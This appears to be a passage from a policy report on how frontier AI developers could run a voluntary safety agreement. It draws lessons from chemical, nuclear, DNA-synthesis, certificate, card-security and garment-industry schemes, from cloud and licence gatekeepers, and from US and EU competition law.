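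*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how little the codes required. They contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose the amount and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled no members for falling short.

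King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. About one in ten companies were members, but they owned roughly a third of the plants.

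Companies were more likely to belong if they were large, had well-known names or polluted more than their peers. The heavier polluters had more to learn from the others, and King and Lenox argue that membership also worked as a "smoke screen", since outsiders could no longer easily tell good performers from bad ones. Total emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme. Non-members improved faster after 1990, perhaps because activists and regulators turned their attention to them.

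In one statistical model, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference disappeared in a second model, which compared each company with itself over time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in a draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticise the first model for not accounting for companies' choice of whether to join, and the second for relying on the few plants whose membership changed.

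To address this problem, the study predicted each plant's membership from the circumstances of its company's other plants. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for instance, might push Dow into the programme without directly changing what its plant in Louisiana emits. Using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, the study found that members' plants did not reduce pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, joining raised members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting it by 6% a year. The method assumes that clean technology does not spread between plants of the same company, which is debatable. Still, neither study found that joining made a company cleaner.

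The association then required every member to have its headquarters and plants certified by an independent auditor and to report performance data for publication on the association's website, according to Quality Digest. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, a period that includes the change to mandatory certification in 2005, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

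One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, and a company can have a well-run system while emitting as much as before. A safety agreement would have the same flaw if its auditor checked that a developer had a testing procedure but never tested the models.

### Nuclear operators and their insurer

American nuclear companies founded a stricter organization, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every operator of a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other operators inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but the operators' chief executives see them.

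The grades also affect the premiums charged by the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures only INPO members. Federal rules require reactor operators to carry about $1 billion of insurance to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a plant after an accident, so a new operator has little practical choice about joining INPO. It also needs a federal licence before it can start a reactor, so the members always know about new operators in advance.

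INPO can draw on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

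King and Lenox name other differences from the chemical industry that could explain INPO's success. INPO had fewer companies to oversee, and regulation had weakened the competition between them, so an operator that shared a safety lesson was seldom helping a rival take its customers. Frontier AI developers compete hard, no regulator can shut down their models because of a private body's findings, and no law makes them insure against a catastrophe. An insurer could still offer cheaper cover to signatories with good evaluation results, but this would attract only developers that wanted insurance.

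### Companies that make DNA to order

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium is a closer parallel to AI developers, because its members compete with sellers who do not follow its rules. The members sell custom DNA to laboratories. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. Three years later, five DNA synthesis companies founded the consortium. Members compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

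The founders invited "any company with significant business in gene synthesis" to join them, according to ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. By 2022 the gene synthesis consortium had 23 members. An applicant must show that it can screen orders, but the consortium does not test it again, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's policy paper *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

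The consortium's coverage is uncertain. The same paper reports the members' estimate that they represent about 80% of the world's capacity to make DNA, and adds that nobody knows how much of the DNA sold has been screened. In 2009 the five founders had claimed 80% of the market, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism*. Capacity and market share are different measures, but if both claims were about right, adding 18 members had not raised the consortium's share, because companies outside it had also grown.

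The often-repeated estimate that a fifth of orders go unscreened is no firmer than the 80% figure, because the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, gets it by subtracting 80% from 100%. The estimate could also be wrong because some non-members may screen their orders and some members may screen badly.

Market share also doesn't show how many companies remain outside. The trade magazine GEN counted 40 to 50 gene synthesis companies around the time of the launch, so the five founders were only about one in nine. Someone who wants a dangerous sequence needs only one careless seller. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets its 2030 target by number of companies, aiming for more than 80% of them to screen both orders and customers. A trigger based on signatories' share of compute, like the 90% line in the running example, has the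 same problem, because it can stay satisfied while several small outsiders do something dangerous.

Screening costs members money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and warns that sellers who skip screening may win the order. He wants Congress to make screening compulsory. Companies that already screen have an obvious interest in seeing their competitors bear the same expense, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry support among the reasons the idea has gained ground in Washington. A bill that would require screening has been before the Senate since January 2026.

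### Verification, expulsion and cost

The three associations differ mainly in how they check their members and what a bad member stands to lose.

| Association | Checks on members | What a poor performer risks | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before outside certification | Self-assessment | Embarrassment among peers | No faster improvement than non-members |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Independent audits of management systems | Loss of certification | No discernible effect on emissions or accidents |
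| INPO | Inspection of each plant by peers | Higher premiums, referral to the regulator | Good in Rees's judgement, but hard to separate from regulation |
| Gene synthesis consortium | A test on entry only | Little, since no outside body supervises it | Unknown |

Weak checks attract companies that want the label. That is not necessarily a fault, because a safety agreement is partly meant to change the conduct of careless companies, which it cannot do while they stay outside. But weak checks do harm when customers and officials trust the label and the careless member does not change. A safety agreement can reduce that risk by having its evaluator test the models directly, repeat the tests after entry and publish whether each signatory passed.

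Expulsion is an awkward penalty in a pacing agreement because it frees the developer from the waiting period, which may be what the developer wants. A chemical company that leaves its association is still subject to environmental law. The founders could require each signatory to agree, when it joins, that if it breaks the rules it will lose its benefits and vote at once but still owe the 60-day wait for another year. They could reserve expulsion for companies that simply ignored their duties.

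Cost matters most to small companies. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) argue in *Competitive Compliance* that screening need not burden new DNA companies, since several screening programs are free. They are campaigning for compulsory screening, so they have a reason to play down the expense, but they acknowledge that paying skilled people to review suspicious orders costs more than the software. Nearly all the companies and scientists they interviewed said the largest burden was not knowing how much screening was enough. Clear standards would therefore help small firms as much as cheap tools would.

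Developers could do the same by giving every signatory the test software and a written pass mark, and by charging fees in proportion to spending on training compute. At a rate of 0.1%, a newcomer with a $16 million training run would pay $16,000. A developer that spent $5 billion would pay $5 million, which would cover most of the evaluator's bill.

### What frontier developers could share

Developers already have a small club of this kind, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members have agreed to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, including details of people who try to break into their systems; and signs that a model has acquired a dangerous capability, for instance in biology or hacking.

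In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to make their models safer. The Forum said it had also used these exchanges to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity questions whose answers have both harmless and dangerous uses. The report contains no numbers and no example of an attack that sharing prevented. Because the Forum was describing its own work, the report is better evidence that companies will share information than that sharing has made much difference.

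Information suits a club because, unlike a stock of fish, it isn't used up as more members share it, and each new developer adds its own reports. If each company finds ten useful weaknesses a month, an outsider knows about its own ten, a member of a three-company club knows about 30, and a member of a four-company club knows about 40. The founders gain from every newcomer, and the benefit of joining grows with the club, so a club that starts small has little to offer at first.

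Many people would object to withholding this information to get companies to join. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so if a member keeps quiet about it, the people harmed may have had no part in the outsider's decision not to join. The companies that stay out may also have the weakest safeguards. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, describes information sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, a much wider group than a club of companies.

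The threat to withhold warnings is not very credible either. Chemical companies learned after Bhopal that the public blames a whole industry for one company's accident, so members of an AI club would want a careless rival to know about a serious flaw. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with companies that are not members, starting with other frontier developers. Sharing with non-members is good for safety, but it removes a reason to join.

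Some information does need restrictions. The Forum intends to share material that it considers too sensitive to publish. For example, a test of whether a model can help make a weapon may reveal which steps are hard. Access should depend on whether a company can keep the material secret, which a non-member could promise in a short confidentiality contract. Members might also stop contributing if outsiders used the information without sharing any of their own, so the contract could require each recipient to report what it finds.

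The table applies this reasoning to what developers could offer.

| What members have | What happens if an outsider lacks it | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of a current attack or a newly found flaw | The same attack may succeed there | Every developer affected, at once |
| Collections of jailbreaks, and tests for dangerous capabilities | It may release an unsafe model | Any developer that keeps them secure and reports its own findings |
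| Safety methods | Its safeguards are weaker | Everyone, with members getting help to put them into practice |
| The shared evaluator's time, a published pass, votes on the rules | Little direct harm to the public | Members only |

The last row lists the benefits that founders can withhold with a clear conscience. An evaluation slot and a published pass would be worth most to a newcomer that sells to hospitals, banks or governments, because those buyers want proof of safety. Jailbreak collections are also most useful to a company with public customers. The fourth company in the running example starts by using its model only for its own research, so it would need none of these until it had something to sell, and by then it could be well into building its next model. Warnings about spies would help it sooner, since an unreleased model is worth stealing, but members ought to give it those warnings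 even if it doesn't join.

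## Pressure through suppliers, customers and licences

The fourth company in the running example needs chips, a data centre and the money to pay for them before it can train its first model, even though it can do without a published pass or a collection of jailbreaks. A fairly small number of companies supply these resources, and any of them could make safety terms a condition of sale.

To make such a condition work, a gatekeeper has to put the terms in its contract, check whether customers keep to them, warn those that don't, and stop supplying any that ignore the warning. Customers also need someone to appeal to, because a gatekeeper can be wrong or can have its own reasons for wanting to drop a customer.

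### Browsers and the removal of Entrust

A secure website sends each visitor's browser a certificate, a file that confirms the site's identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. A careless authority could give a criminal a certificate for a bank's website, so each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities it trusts. If a site's certificate comes from any other authority, the browser shows a full-page warning, so public websites have little reason to buy from an authority that is not on the list.

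The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, writes common rules called the Baseline Requirements. The browser makers, not the Forum, enforce them. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires every authority on Chrome's list to follow the latest version of these rules, so an amendment applies to all of them without new signatures. Each authority is also responsible for any subordinate authority under it, which works like a flow-down clause.

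New certificate authorities sometimes face stricter rules than existing ones, but only temporarily. Google at first required only applicants to support automatic certificate renewal. In February 2026 it extended the rule to every authority, starting in March 2027. Existing authorities get time to adjust instead of a permanent exemption. This is similar to the shrinking founders' share suggested for a compute cap.

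Much of the checking happens on a public tracker, where authorities report their own mistakes and anyone can question them. Mozilla (2025), which makes the Firefox browser, counted roughly 160 such incidents in a year.

Entrust, an American security company, lost its place on these lists in 2024. It had issued about 26,668 certificates without a web address that the rules required, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024). The mistake was fairly harmless, but Entrust knowingly kept making it for a time and was slow to withdraw the faulty certificates. In May Mozilla pointed out that Entrust had promised in 2020 to fix similar failings, and gave it until 7 June to deliver a report with measurable targets. Entrust met the deadline, but commenters on Mozilla's mailing list objected that many of the report's steps were vague and that some repeated the 2020 promises.

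On 27 June, Google announced that Chrome would reject certificates that Entrust issued after 11 November, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments (*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2024). Older certificates would work until they expired, which gave websites time to find another supplier. Google also warned in Google's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* that it could remove Entrust sooner if Entrust stopped following the rules. Mozilla dropped Entrust about a month later, according to a report reposted on Slashdot. Entrust (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

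An authority can also lose its place when the rules change. On 10 July 2026 Google told the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional that some of its certificates did not meet a requirement in that year's policy. Google set a cut-off of 30 September, and Firmaprofesional decided to ask for removal instead of seeking an exemption. The company's account is on Mozilla's public tracker (Bugzilla, 2026).

The appeal is the weak step, because Google's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025) leaves decisions to Google's "sole discretion" and says Google need not justify any of them. Google did publish its reasons for removing Entrust, but it runs its own certificate authority, so it was judging a competitor.

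Browser makers can be strict because they lose little by removing a certificate authority. Many other authorities sell much the same product, and a website can switch in days. A supplier of AI computing has more to lose by cutting off a customer. At $2 per chip per hour, a customer with 10,000 chips pays about $175 million a year.

### The card security standard

American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to write common rules for protecting card data. Like the CA/Browser Forum, the Council leaves enforcement to others. Each card brand decides who must comply and how to enforce the rules (PCI Security Standards Council, 2012).

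The card brands reach merchants through a chain of contracts. A network such as Visa binds the banks that process card payments, each bank binds its merchants, and the merchants have to bind any company that handles card data for them. A new shop is therefore covered automatically before its first card sale, even if no one at Visa has heard of it.

Visa requires an outside assessment of merchants with more than six million Visa transactions a year, while a small shop can usually fill in a questionnaire instead. If a merchant doesn't meet the requirements, the network can charge the merchant's bank, which normally passes the cost on. In the worst case, the merchant loses the right to take cards.

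But the standard covers far more companies than comply with it. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and by mid-December hackers had stolen the details of about 40 million cards. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported in 2020 that only about 28% of organisations were fully compliant when assessors checked them between annual reviews. Banks earn fees on every sale, so they are reluctant to cut off a merchant over a missing security control. An AI gatekeeper paid by the developers it is supposed to police would be reluctant for the same reason.

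### The Bangladesh Accord

Customers can be gatekeepers too. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The following month clothing brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. About 220 brands eventually joined, most of them European, and the Accord covered more than 1,600 factories.

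Factories did not sign the 2013 Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, but each brand that signed promised to make its suppliers accept independent inspections, repair what the inspectors found, and publish the results. If a factory refused, the brand had to give notice, then a warning, and then stop buying. The other signatories had to stop buying too, so the factory could not replace one signatory's orders with another's. A factory that took its first order from a signatory in 2015 came under the same rules as one that had supplied signatories for years.

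When the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the initial inspections, and the Accord had barred roughly a hundred factories, about one in sixteen, from supplying the brands. Most owners evidently preferred repairs to losing their customers. The brands had also promised to make repairs affordable, for example by paying higher prices or offering loans. Affordability would matter to a young AI developer too.

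The Accord also bound the gatekeepers, because unions could take a brand to arbitration if it failed to press its suppliers. In January 2018 one brand agreed to pay more than $2 million to settle such a case. Card networks and browser makers face no similar outside enforcement. If a cloud company promised to police its customers, an outside party, such as the shared auditor, would probably need the right to sue it.

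The Accord covered only factories that supplied its members. Bangladesh had several thousand garment factories in all, and those that sold only to other buyers could carry on as before.

### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Cloud companies' standard policies already forbid uses such as illegal activity, attacks on other systems and spam. These rules generally concern harm to other people, and do not require customers to test new models for dangerous capabilities. Chip companies can also set conditions through the software needed to use their chips. Nvidia, for example, has barred the use of its consumer graphics drivers in most data centres since about the end of 2017, for commercial reasons. It has signed the White House Accord, but that pledge does not oblige it to impose any conditions on its buyers.

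*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using compute providers, the companies that run AI data centres, as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Providers would secure the models, keep records of who used how much computing, verify what large customers report, and restrict those that break the rules. The paper mainly proposes legal duties, and it builds on an executive order by President Biden that his successor revoked in January 2025. But it also suggests that providers could add safety conditions to their terms of service and enforce them without a government.

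Their assessment of what providers could do with the technology of 2024 shows which conditions would work.

| Task | Feasible? |
|---|---|
| Establish who a large customer is | Probably, with a rigorous process |
| Recognise a very large training run | Probably |
| Count the operations it used | Yes |
| See which data or safety tests the customer used | Not without access to its code or data |
| Cut off a customer | Yes, and providers already do |
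| Cut off one particular model | Not without access to its code or data |

A provider can therefore enforce a compute threshold but not the 60-day waiting period. It can probably tell that a customer is running a finished model at scale, but not whether the model is answering the public's questions or helping to build its successor. The provider should only check whether the customer has a contract with the shared auditor, whose staff can look inside the company. Merchants' banks do something similar when they ask for an assessor's report.

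Suppose the cloud company that serves the fourth company has agreed to this. Its contract could require any customer to sign the auditor's standard text before using more than 2.8 million chip-hours in a year. If each chip performs at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is the least chip time that could produce 10²⁵ FLOP. A newcomer with 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about 12 days. At the 35% utilisation assumed earlier, its training run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP three weeks later.

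The check needs only billing records. A newcomer that split its chips evenly between two clouds would reach the limit at each after 23 days, before its run passed 10²⁵. With four clouds, it would reach the limit after 47 days, two weeks after the run had passed 10²⁵. The clouds should therefore send their totals to the auditor, who can add them up.

The warning could give the customer 30 days to sign or to show that it had split its chips among many small projects. If it did neither, the cloud company would refuse new training runs but let the customer's existing services to outside users run for a few more months, much as Google let Entrust's older certificates keep working. This would give those users, such as a hospital relying on the newcomer's model, time to switch suppliers.

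An independent arbitrator should hear any appeal quickly, because two weeks without training would cost a company with 10,000 rented chips about $6.7 million in rent alone. While the arbitrator decides, the customer could be allowed to continue a training run it had already started, but not to start a larger one.

Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because the rules would apply only to customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That may be too optimistic for a private version, in which established developers would help write the terms. An agreement among several suppliers to refuse a customer also raises legal questions.

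A cloud company also has to be willing to turn away a developer that hasn't signed the agreement. This is easiest when chips are scarce, since another customer will take them at once. In a glut, the company would be much more tempted to make the sale anyway.

### Licences on model weights

A newcomer that builds on another company's published weights needs a licence to use them, and the licence can set conditions. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that was free for most companies. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse.

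The user limit in Llama 2's licence works more like a fixed list of large companies than a threshold, because Meta counted users in the calendar month before the model's release. A start-up that adopted Llama 2 and reached 700 million users three years later would not need Meta's permission. Later versions of Llama used the same wording with new dates.

The licence for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model, released in July 2025, requires any product that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. This duty is trivial, but the threshold covers newcomers much better than Meta's because it has no cut-off date, so it applies to companies whenever they grow past it.

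A safety agreement could attach a more serious duty to a trigger like that. Signatories that publish weights could require anyone who adds more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, at any time, to sign the standard text first and to put the same condition on any version they release. The newcomer that trained an open model for another 165 days would have to sign within about a month of starting.

Licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibits military uses, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it could not take back the files. It is also unclear whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, the licence binds only as a contract, and someone who got a copy from a third party could argue that they never agreed to it.

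### OpenAI's decision on Cursor

AI companies already refuse customers for their own reasons. Cursor is a coding tool that offers AI models from several developers. SpaceX, which owns xAI, announced in June 2026 that it would buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares, and completed the deal in August (Shah and Kalia, Reuters). Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

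On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. It says that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also refused to supply Cursor with future models, including Astra.

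A clause about ownership let OpenAI cut off Cursor because it distrusted the new owner. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of breaking any terms, and it did not need a check or a warning first. It gave 76 days' notice, the longest its contract allowed. In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf said Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice of a similar cut, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. A safety agreement could use a change of ownership as a trigger more fairly, by letting a supplier cancel only if the new owner refuses to sign the agreement.

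The refusal probably did Cursor little harm. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Programmers could also keep using those models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. A supplier's refusal puts little pressure on a company when other suppliers sell a substitute, and even less when resellers still offer the supplier's own product.

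Truell added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". OpenAI sells a competing coding agent, Codex, and *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, describes the withdrawal as turning model access into a competitive tool. OpenAI may be sincerely worried about its terms, but it also had a commercial reason to withdraw. If OpenAI had cited a safety agreement instead, outsiders would have found it just as hard to tell which reason was behind the decision.

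### How a newcomer can avoid the gatekeepers

Each input has its own gatekeeper and its own way round.

| What a newcomer needs | Who could set the terms | How it could avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | Cloud companies | Build a data centre, or rent from a cloud outside the scheme |
| Chips | Nvidia and other chip designers | Buy from a maker or reseller outside the scheme |
| Money | Investors and lenders | Rely on a rich founder or parent company |
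| Model weights | Developers that publish them | Use weights with a permissive licence |
| Customers | Businesses, governments and app stores | Keep the model for its own research |

A developer that owns its chips does not have to meet a cloud company's terms. xAI says it built a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, about a year after Musk announced the company. The chip company's last chance to impose terms on such a newcomer is when it sells the chips. After that, it can withhold only software updates, support and the next generation of chips, which puts pressure only slowly on a developer that needs two months to train a model.

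Investors could act earlier, because a start-up usually needs money before it needs chips. Their contract could require the company to sign the safety agreement before its first training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Banks have set similar conditions since 2003, when ten of them adopted the Equator Principles, which are environmental and social standards for the large projects they finance. But a company backed by someone as wealthy as Musk can choose investors who don't set this condition.

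**Suppliers in other countries.** A Chinese newcomer can rent computing from Alibaba or buy chips from Huawei, and neither has much reason to enforce an American agreement. Heim and colleagues consider adoption by many countries essential even for a scheme backed by law, since AI work could otherwise move to places with looser oversight. They add that such rules might make it harder for American cloud providers to sell abroad. Foreign developers still depend partly on American hardware. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips, though Nvidia would have had no leverage over the company once it had them.

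DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. It could put stricter terms on its next model, but not on the copies of R1 that people already have. A newcomer that starts from free weights still needs computing power to improve them, so the cloud clause would cover the one that added 165 days of training. It would not cover a company that made a smaller improvement and got most of the original model's ability for free.

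**Suppliers that are rivals or investors.** Google develops models, designs chips, rents out computing and owns part of Anthropic. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after that company reorganised in October 2025. Such a supplier may be too quick to cut off a competitor and too slow to cut off a developer it partly owns, because it would lose a customer and reduce the value of its stake. The auditor, not the supplier, should therefore decide when a developer has broken the terms, and publish the decision. The supplier would then have to apply the decision to its own models and those of companies it has invested in, and the other signatories could see whether it had.

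## Competition law: when admission rules and pressure are illegal

An auditor's published decision can protect a newcomer from a biased supplier. But if several suppliers or developers act on that decision together, competition law applies, because rivals have agreed how to treat another company. In the United States the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Section 1 applies when three rivals promise each other to wait 60 days before using their new models, but not when one company decides alone to wait, because it has made no agreement.

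Customers and competitors can sue for three times what an illegal agreement cost them. The government can ask a court to stop the conduct, and in the worst cases, such as secret price fixing, it can prosecute the people involved.

### Agreements that courts condemn outright

The Supreme Court reads Section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints. Judges treat some agreements as illegal per se, without examining their effects. These usually include price fixing, dividing up markets and bare agreements to limit output. Judges weigh most other agreements under the rule of reason, asking whether the parties have enough market power to do harm, what benefits the agreement brings, and whether a less restrictive agreement would bring the same benefits.

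Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output. If the court decided that limiting output was the agreement's only purpose, a safety justification would probably not save it. The firm thinks companies would be in a much better legal position if they jointly funded safety research while each set its own development timetable.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing prices until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to low-quality, dangerous work. The Court replied that nobody can defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. Supporters of pacing make a similar argument, since they believe competition makes developers move too fast. But they could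 point out that the engineers' rule covered simple and complex projects alike, whereas a wait that begins only when a model fails a danger test targets a specific hazard.

### Four cases on membership and pressure

**Associated Press (1945).** The Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, let each member object when a competitor in its own city applied. The applicant then needed a majority vote of the members and had to pay 10% of all the regular dues that its direct competitors had paid since 1900. The Chicago Sun, founded in 1941, applied and was opposed by the Chicago Tribune, and it failed to get in. The Supreme Court held that these rules broke the Sherman Act, even though newspapers could buy news from other agencies. The Associated Press could still set conditions for joining, but members could have no special power over a competitor's application, and admission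 decisions could not take into account the effect on competition with existing members.

**Fashion Originators' Guild (1941).** Dress designers in the Guild agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked other manufacturers' copies of their designs, and more than 12,000 retailers signed up to cooperate. The Guild sent inspectors into shops and set up tribunals, with appeals, to decide whether a dress was a copy. The Supreme Court upheld an order to stop the boycott. It held that the designers could not justify the boycott even if copying was unlawful, because private companies had no right to enforce such a rule together.

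**Northwest Wholesale Stationers (1985).** About 100 office supply shops owned a wholesale cooperative and shared its profits. In 1974 the cooperative barred members from also running wholesale businesses, but a grandfather clause let an existing member, Pacific Stationery, stay. In 1978 it expelled Pacific without notice, reasons or a hearing, which cost Pacific about $10,000 a year in profit payments. The Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal. It said judges should do so only if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need, and that the lack of a hearing did not determine whether the expulsion was illegal.

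**Allied Tube (1988).** The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American governments adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in tall buildings. Allied Tube and other companies with an interest in steel pipes recruited 230 people to join and vote, and the proposal lost by 394 to 390. A jury awarded a maker of plastic pipes $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples. Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which the antitrust laws allow. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the company had won the vote inside a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result.

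### Admission rules that follow from the cases

The founders of a safety agreement should publish criteria that an outsider can check, such as signing a standard text and agreeing to give the evaluator access. The evaluator or an independent panel should decide on applications, without considering whether a new signatory would take business from the others. Under these rules, the three founders could not reject the fourth company for catching up with them.

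Entry fees can also raise competition law problems. The Associated Press fee was based on what earlier members had already spent, as a charge to repay countries for rebuilding a fish stock would be. Courts are more likely to accept a fee based on the cost of testing a new signatory.

It also helps to give rejected applicants written reasons and a right to appeal, although neither is a full defence. The stationers' cooperative survived its case without having held a hearing, and the Guild lost despite its tribunals. Written reasons help the founders show a court that they applied the published criteria, and an appeal can correct a mistake before it leads to a lawsuit. Membership should also become easier to obtain as it becomes more important. If hospitals and banks won't buy from a developer without a published pass, the evaluator controls something that competitors need and should test non-members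 for a reasonable fee.

Two American statutes reward this kind of openness. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the actual loss if the companies have notified the government. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for pacing. A 2004 law extends similar protection to standards organisations that have open participation, a balance of interests, fair procedures, appeals and decisions by consensus, but not to the companies that take part in them. The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could qualify, but not if those three companies controlled its votes.

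### The European Commission's conditions

Article 101 of the main EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting "technical development". Under that rule, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The case shows why officials distrust rivals who set a safety or environmental standard among themselves, since the agreed standard can become a ceiling.

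Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an ordinary technical standard normally raises no competition problem if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair and non-discriminatory terms.

Standards that pursue sustainability goals, such as less pollution or better working conditions, can go further and bind the companies that adopt them. The Commission is unlikely to object if such a standard meets six conditions:

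- The procedure is transparent, and every interested competitor can take part in choosing the standard.
- Companies that do not want to take part have no duty to comply.
- Participants may have binding duties but remain free to apply a higher standard.
- Participants exchange no sensitive commercial information beyond what the standard requires.
- Companies that did not help to write the standard can adopt it later on non-discriminatory terms.
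- Either the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market.

It is unclear whether AI safety counts as a sustainability goal, because the guidelines' long list of examples includes human rights and resilient infrastructure but not AI safety. If it does count, open accession and a standard text would satisfy the condition about latecomers. Pressure through suppliers is a problem under the condition protecting companies that stay out, because the fourth company would have little freedom to stay out if the cloud companies agreed to refuse it service until it signed.

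The 60-day wait would probably have trouble meeting the last condition. Three leading developers would together have more than 20% of the market, so they would need to show that slower progress did not significantly reduce quality for customers. An agreement that fails a condition is not automatically illegal, but the companies have to defend it on its own facts. They could try to show that its benefits reach consumers and could not be achieved with a milder restriction.

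### The waiver request and the Banks-Schiff bill

Accounts differ on what the companies want from the American government. Amodei's September essay raised the idea of an antitrust waiver, and *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The narrow waiver would cover an exchange of warnings, but only the broad exemption would also cover the 60-day wait.

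Senators had started work on an exemption before Amodei's essay. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026, presenting it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The announcement from Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), quotes support from Google and AI safety campaign groups. Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division until February, called the exemption well crafted.

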